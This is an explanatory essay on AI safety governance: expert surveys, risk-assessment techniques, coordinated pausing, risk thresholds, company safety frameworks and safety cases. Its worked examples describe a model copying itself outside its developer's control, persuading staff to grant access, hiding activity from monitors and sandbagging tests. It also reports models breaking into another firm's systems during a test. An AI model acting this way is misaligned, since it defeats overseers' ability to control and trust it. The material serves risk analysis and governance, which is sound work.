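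The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that safety-minded people may be over-represented among the survey's respondents. Schuett and his co-authors had conceded that they probably favoured experts they knew and that people who replied might differ from those who did not. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic and none listed OpenAI. Schuett and his co-authors also acknowledged that they had mostly invited people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and suggested that future surveys include safety engineers and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These people have the most experience with the practices that Schuett wants AI companies to adopt.

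The evaluators also questioned the choice of statements. Some came from the labs' own practices and plans, so lab staff may have been endorsing what their employers already did. Schuett and his co-authors interpret the higher agreement among lab staff as a sign that people closer to the technology support the practices more, but the data fit both explanations.

Another criticism is that respondents could agree with practices in principle without saying whether they would still want red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a release. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which leaves between 13 and 22 seconds per statement, depending on how many optional ones they answered. Schuett and his co-authors accepted that the abstract wording probably raised agreement but called this "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of practices that had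 broad support. This is a reasonable defence of the survey as a way to set an agenda, but it does not justify citing the 98% figure in favour of a particular audit law, since respondents never saw one.

The paper also concludes that labs need to improve their risk management, but it is hard to see how that follows from the ratings, which record what experts want labs to do, not what labs do. The paper's evidence of what labs do was an apparent lack of risk management structures, which Schuett also noted in his own papers. This evidence came from public information and would have been just as strong without the survey.

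### Later surveys

In 2024, 76 experts assessed how effective various measures would be against systemic risks from general-purpose AI, rather than whether companies should adopt them. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US-based experts about the feasibility and desirability of 11 categories of legal and policy measures. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They considered voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising options, and mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising.

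This can be reconciled with the 2023 result, in which almost everyone wanted third-party audits. The 2023 respondents said what labs should do, while the later panel judged what governments could usefully make them do. An expert can favour audits and still doubt that an audit mandate would pass or work well. Romanosky and colleagues expected little from the federal government and more from the states, and Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement.

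Audits remain a popular proposal. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a review of 13 documents that recommend ways to reduce AI risk, found testing and auditing in 12 of them, more than any other type of measure. Staged deployment, in which a company releases a model to a few users before many, appeared in only five. The review notes that these counts do not show how important a measure is or how many companies have adopted it.

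The 2023 survey could not measure adoption, which requires asking the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. Its company questionnaire includes 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, six on outside testing before release and three on internal deployment, although companies' answers about themselves also need checking.

### How a company could assess risk before release

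Nearly all the experts surveyed supported risk assessment, but their agreement does not settle how to do it. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for methods in an international standard and in the practices of finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques and selected ten that could handle risks to society as a whole, including unlikely but catastrophic ones.

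| Step | Technique | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Scenario analysis | Develops several possible futures and looks for dangers in each |
| | Fishbone method | Works backwards from a harmful event, repeatedly asking how it could happen |
| | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps |
| Analyse risks | Causal mapping | Draws how events cause and reinforce one another |
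| | Delphi technique | Collects expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds |
| | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how each event would change the likelihood of the others |
| | Bow tie analysis | Maps the safeguards before and after a harmful event |
| | System-theoretic process analysis | Examines how a whole system of controls could fail |
| Evaluate risks | Checklists | Answers standard questions when a routine decision comes up |
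| | Risk matrices | Ranks risks by likelihood and consequence |

Suppose a company is about to train a new model and worries that the model might copy itself to computers outside the company's control. It could start by using the Delphi technique to estimate how likely this is. A facilitator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately and give their reasons. The facilitator then shares the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates. They usually repeat this for two to four rounds, until they agree or stop changing their minds.

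In this example, four forecasters might put the chance at about 2% and a fifth at 20%. The fifth explains that the training servers have an internet connection for software updates. The others had overlooked the connection, so some raise their estimates. The company gets a better forecast and learns of a weakness it can fix.

For near-term forecasts of measurable quantities, the Delphi technique is usually more accurate than averaging individual judgements or holding an open discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which a panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in American mental health care would occur over 30 years. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, which have never happened, and Koessler and Schuett warn against taking such forecasts at face value. Outside experts may also need confidential information that the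 company is unwilling to share.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the technique with 272 experts. On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as summaries of what experts believe and do not claim they are calibrated.

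Bow tie analysis helps a company check its safeguards. Staff draw the harmful event, here the model copying itself, in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The causes might be that the model finds a route to outside hardware or persuades an employee to give it access. Between the causes and the event, staff write preventive safeguards, such as cutting the servers off from the internet and requiring two people to approve any access. The consequences might be that copies survive a shutdown or that nobody notices them. Safeguards to limit these consequences include an automated search for copies and an incident response plan. A cause or consequence with no safeguard next to it shows where the company is exposed.

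The diagram is quick to draw, but it treats each chain of events separately. If the model persuaded an employee to help it, that employee might both grant it access and switch off the search for copies, defeating safeguards on both sides of the diagram. Koessler and Schuett therefore consider the method unsuitable for risks with complex interactions, such as those created by competition between companies. They add that it often records what staff already know, and that a detailed diagram could help an attacker.

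System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to find failures that arise from interactions. Analysts first state the outcome to avoid, such as losing control of the model, and the conditions that could lead to it. They then draw who or what controls what. In the example, an automated monitor watches the model, an engineer reads the monitor's reports, and the engineer can cut the network connection. For each such action, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe:

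- The engineer does not cut the connection while the model is copying itself.
- The engineer cuts it in the wrong circumstances, for instance when the search for copies depends on it.
- The engineer cuts it too late, after a copy has left.
- The engineer cuts it in time but restores it too soon, before finding every copy.

Next, they look for causes. The engineer may do nothing because the monitor reports nothing, perhaps because the model has learned to hide its activity. In that case, the model escapes even though the engineer follows the procedure and the network switch works. A bow tie diagram might have shown the monitor and the switch as two safeguards without showing that the switch depends on the monitor.

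STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and there is no standard way to do it. Its inventors say it finds more causes than other techniques, but others dispute this, and it may find different causes rather than more. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow tie diagram and using STPA for complicated problems. They expect it to be more useful for keeping a dangerous model under control than for giving it the right goals.

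Risk matrices are easier to use but can mislead. If a company divides one large risk into ten smaller ones, each may look minor. Comparing a pandemic with lasting damage to public debate also requires ethical judgements that a matrix cannot resolve. Where likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, the authors suggest rating the vulnerability of the company or society instead.

Koessler and Schuett say the ten techniques they review are obvious to risk managers in other fields and insufficient for AI, where companies also need purpose-built methods such as dangerous capability evaluations. They offer no evidence that any of the ten has made an AI company safer. They left out methods for making people perform routine tasks reliably because, in 2023, no routine task at these companies seemed able to cause a catastrophe if done badly. They said this choice should be revisited if employees came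 to oversee dangerous systems. Companies now monitor AI agents that work inside their own networks, so the omitted methods are worth reconsidering.

AI companies seem to have been slow to adopt such methods. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that their published safety policies generally did not draw on the risk management literature and lacked a systematic way to identify risks. Companies may use some of the techniques without publishing the results, as Koessler and Schuett assumed in 2023.

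### Coordinated pausing

A company that finds a dangerous capability during an assessment may be reluctant to stop, because its competitors could carry on. At a workshop held during the 2023 survey, participants pointed out that labs might accept lower profits for more safety only if other labs did the same. Alaga and Schuett addressed this problem later that year in *Coordinated Pausing*.

In their scheme, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) summarises it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers receive a warning so they can pause too. They resume only after someone has analysed the capability, adequate precautions are in place and the models meet set safety thresholds. The scheme therefore depends on labs warning one another, but notifying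 other labs was the least popular practice in the survey.

In a voluntary version, developers make no commitments and pause only under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern, but any developer can ignore the pressure. In another version, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify one another of failures and to pause. A contract is harder to abandon, but it raises more antitrust concern because it is an agreement between competitors to hold back products.

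Antitrust became a political issue in 2026. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and freedom from antitrust law. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of having already illegally agreed to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,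 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do together. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of contributors in November. One possible answer it offered was that existing principles are already enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. A pause that begins only when a model fails an independent test and ends once precautions are in place would fit that description better than a general slowdown. The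 companies would still have to agree beforehand on which test results would trigger it.

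## Risk thresholds, safety frameworks and safety cases

Companies cannot agree to pause after a failed test until someone decides what counts as failing. By 2024, the developers that had defined failure had mostly done so by what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, started instead from the amount of harm society is willing to risk and asked how a company could use that limit to make a decision about a model.

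### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that the 2023 white paper gave as an example. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10<sup>25</sup>, to classify general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. Because computation predicts danger poorly, Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

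A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which added safety measures become necessary, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Companies can test for such capabilities, which indicate danger better than the amount of computation used to train a model. But the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can get access to the model and how well society can defend itself.

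A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how likely and how severe a harm may be. UK nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these thresholds, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

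A risk threshold is the only one of the three that refers to the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by the capability thresholds. To connect the two, a company needs a risk model, which maps how a capability could lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues thought companies were already doing this but mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood may set its limits too strictly, for instance by holding back a model that no attacker could access.

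### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model is allowed to raise the yearly chance of a given catastrophic cyberattack by at most 1 in 10,000. Five groups try each year, and without the model each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Because these chances are so small, their sum is a good approximation of the overall chance.

| Model | Chance for each group | Overall yearly chance | Increase | Result |
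|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | | |
| Capability level A | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | Allowed |
| Capability level B | 5 in 100,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | Not allowed without safeguards |

The capability threshold therefore lies between A and B, at the point where the model raises each group's chance to 3 in 100,000. The company would look for test tasks that only a model near that level could complete. It could still release a level B model if its safeguards removed at least half of the extra risk.

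Now suppose there are really 50 groups. Level A then adds 5 in 10,000, five times the limit, although the model is the same. Because a single wrong assumption can reverse the result, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests, without automatically blocking the release.

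### Objections to risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues accepted that unreliable estimates are the main limitation of their proposal. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. They suggested collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, and relying more on estimates as these improve. Until then, the problem remains even if companies use the estimates only to set capability thresholds. In the example, the mistake about the number of groups puts the capability threshold in the wrong place too. But this approach lets a company make the estimate and have it checked well before it has to decide on a particular release.

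Setting a risk limit in advance stops managers from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, but it also gives the company an incentive to produce an estimate just below the limit. The authors proposed that regulators verify the estimates and that companies involve outside assessors. Separate assessors could also estimate different steps, such as how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen and how much it helps them release it, which would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate.

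Setting a limit also requires value judgements, such as how to weigh deaths against scientific advances, how much to spend on precautions, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, so it is better to discuss them openly.

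They considered regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limits, but encouraged companies to start experimenting. To inform governments, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The survey ran between August and October 2024, alongside a public consultation. Like the ratings in the 2023 survey of safety practices, the answers can show where experts agree, but not how much risk the public should have to bear.

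### Measuring risk against competitors

The limit in the example applies to marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes over a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally preferred this measure for harms that also occur without AI, such as cyberattacks. The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline, which might be a world without AI, the models of 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's current one.

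In the invented example with five groups, suppose one company releases a model at level A. A second company uses that model as its baseline and releases one that raises each group's chance from 2 to 4 in 100,000. A third company's model then raises it from 4 to 6 in 100,000. Each company has added at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk relative to its own baseline, but together they have added 2.5 in 10,000.

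Several companies have kept the option of reasoning this way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a GovAI brief co-authored by Schuett, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with a published safety framework referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | Version examined | How competitors' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press for US regulation |
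| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust safeguards if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, but must announce this and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
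| Microsoft | February 2025 | It compares a model with available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It compares a model with public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The companies' reasoning has some force, because one company's strict safeguards may do little for public safety if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues replied that a company would have to know that the rival model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not increase the total risk. It will often lack the information to judge the first two. The third may be false, because attackers may not know about the rival model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage by using both models together. Accidents, such as harmful health advice, also become more common as more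 people use poorly protected models.

The authors feared that one careless company could trigger a sudden race to the bottom, or that many small increases in risk could add up unnoticed. They cited no case of a company using such a clause to lower its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would slow a decline, but the least careful company would still determine how far safeguards could fall.

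### Grading safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposes seven criteria for judging safety frameworks and 21 indicators that make the criteria more specific. Graders mark a framework on each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard).

| What graders want to know | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
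| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Empowerment concerns whether the people who implement the framework have enough resources and independence. The authors suggested grading frameworks through a survey of experts (the simplest method), the Delphi technique or an audit. Auditors could look at internal information, which matters most for judging whether a company follows its framework. Separate marks are useful because an average would hide the difference between a company that ignores an excellent plan and one that faithfully follows a weak plan.

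Later evaluations by other groups found weaknesses that the rubric was meant to expose. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

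Few companies had set risk thresholds of the kind Koessler and colleagues recommended. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance, Meta 24%, OpenAI 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 3%. All five scored zero for having a process to define one. These figures cover only one part of risk management, and the institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its 2026 index.

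### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund (Schuett's current name) reviewed the change for GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

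Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but will not commit to them alone. The company argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

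In exchange, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain its decisions to go ahead. They also cover some models used only inside the company. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match competitors' more effective safeguards where it can do so at similar cost.

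Williams and Freund worried that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering as much transparency. They also objected that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework". They wanted more binding commitments, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals, and a stronger push for regulation.

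Even so, they became more positive after studying the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the previous version had let it lower its safeguards if a rival did not match them. Using that clause would have given the company a reason to argue that it contributed little to the risk. They thought it was better to admit the constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

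Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some people were less forgiving and now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund's argument for honesty is persuasive about which of its options Anthropic should have chosen in 2026, but it does less to excuse the company for leaving that impression uncorrected for more than two years.

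The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. This resembles the incentive problem Koessler and colleagues described for risk estimates. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

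### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, defines the higher threshold more precisely. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for growth of about 81-fold.

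On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive non-public data, so Anthropic was no longer the only one assessing its work on this question.

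The new documents have produced some of the transparency that Williams and Freund hoped for. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that the company had left those filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The disclosure is to the company's credit, but it shows that a published safeguard may not cover every use of a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met a safeguard-testing goal in October, three months early.

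On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company thus voluntarily did part of what it had stopped promising to do nine months earlier. The pause did not extend to development, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a development pause infeasible and undesirable. He also outlined legislation with mandatory audits and limits on the speed of AI progress, which partly meets Williams and Freund's request for advocacy.

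OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. "High" capabilities could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, while "Critical" ones could open unprecedented routes. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also uses capability thresholds. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind holds that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones.

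### Safety cases

In place of fixed lists of future safeguards, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Aviation and nuclear power already use a formal version of this, the safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Marie Buhl, Schuett and three colleagues explained how it could work for AI in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). A safety case has four parts:

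- The scope states which system the case covers and how people will use it.
- The objectives state what counts as safe enough, for instance staying below a risk threshold.
- The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence, such as test results, supports the arguments.

The burden of proof is on the developer. Arthur Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues worked out one kind of argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). It is an inability argument, which means that the model is safe because it cannot do enough damage even if someone tries to misuse it. In outline, a developer would argue as follows:

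1. The model does not have capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk in its intended use.
2. This is true because the developer has identified the important ways in which such a model could help attackers, for example by guiding a novice through an attack.
3. For each of these, the developer has chosen proxy tasks, which are test tasks that a model would need to master before it could provide that help.
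4. The tests give the model suitable tools and enough attempts to show its full ability.
5. The model performs too poorly on the tasks to provide dangerous help.

Laying out the argument this way lets a reviewer see which step is weakest. It is often the third, because test tasks differ from real attacks. A model that fails to complete an attack alone may still save a skilled criminal weeks of work, and the developer may also have overlooked a way of causing harm. The fourth step fails if the testers do not bring out the model's full ability, or if the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

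Confirmation bias affects every step. Staff who have to show that a model is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and a long, orderly document can make a weak case look strong. A company can ask a separate team to argue the opposite and have outside assessors review the evidence, though neither will help with a danger nobody has thought of.

The template suited models that were clearly too weak to be dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. An inability argument requires the developer to rule them out, so it would fail for Astra even if the model lacked them. OpenAI's models had also broken into another company's live systems during a test that July. A general claim of inability in cyber operations is no longer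 credible for models this strong, but developers can still credibly argue inability for much weaker models or for particular attacks.

Developers of the strongest models must instead argue that their safeguards work, which is harder because attackers keep adapting. Anthropic expects the same change in arguments about models that might sabotage their developer's work. These arguments may at first rely heavily on what models cannot do, but will later need evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the models' own tendencies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already combines these kinds of evidence. It makes eight claims, starting with the models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and going on to how likely safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that models may hide more ability, and notice tests more often, than it believes.

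Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the company included the review. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers who reach the research automation threshold consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence, because by then these systems may be doing much of the analysis.
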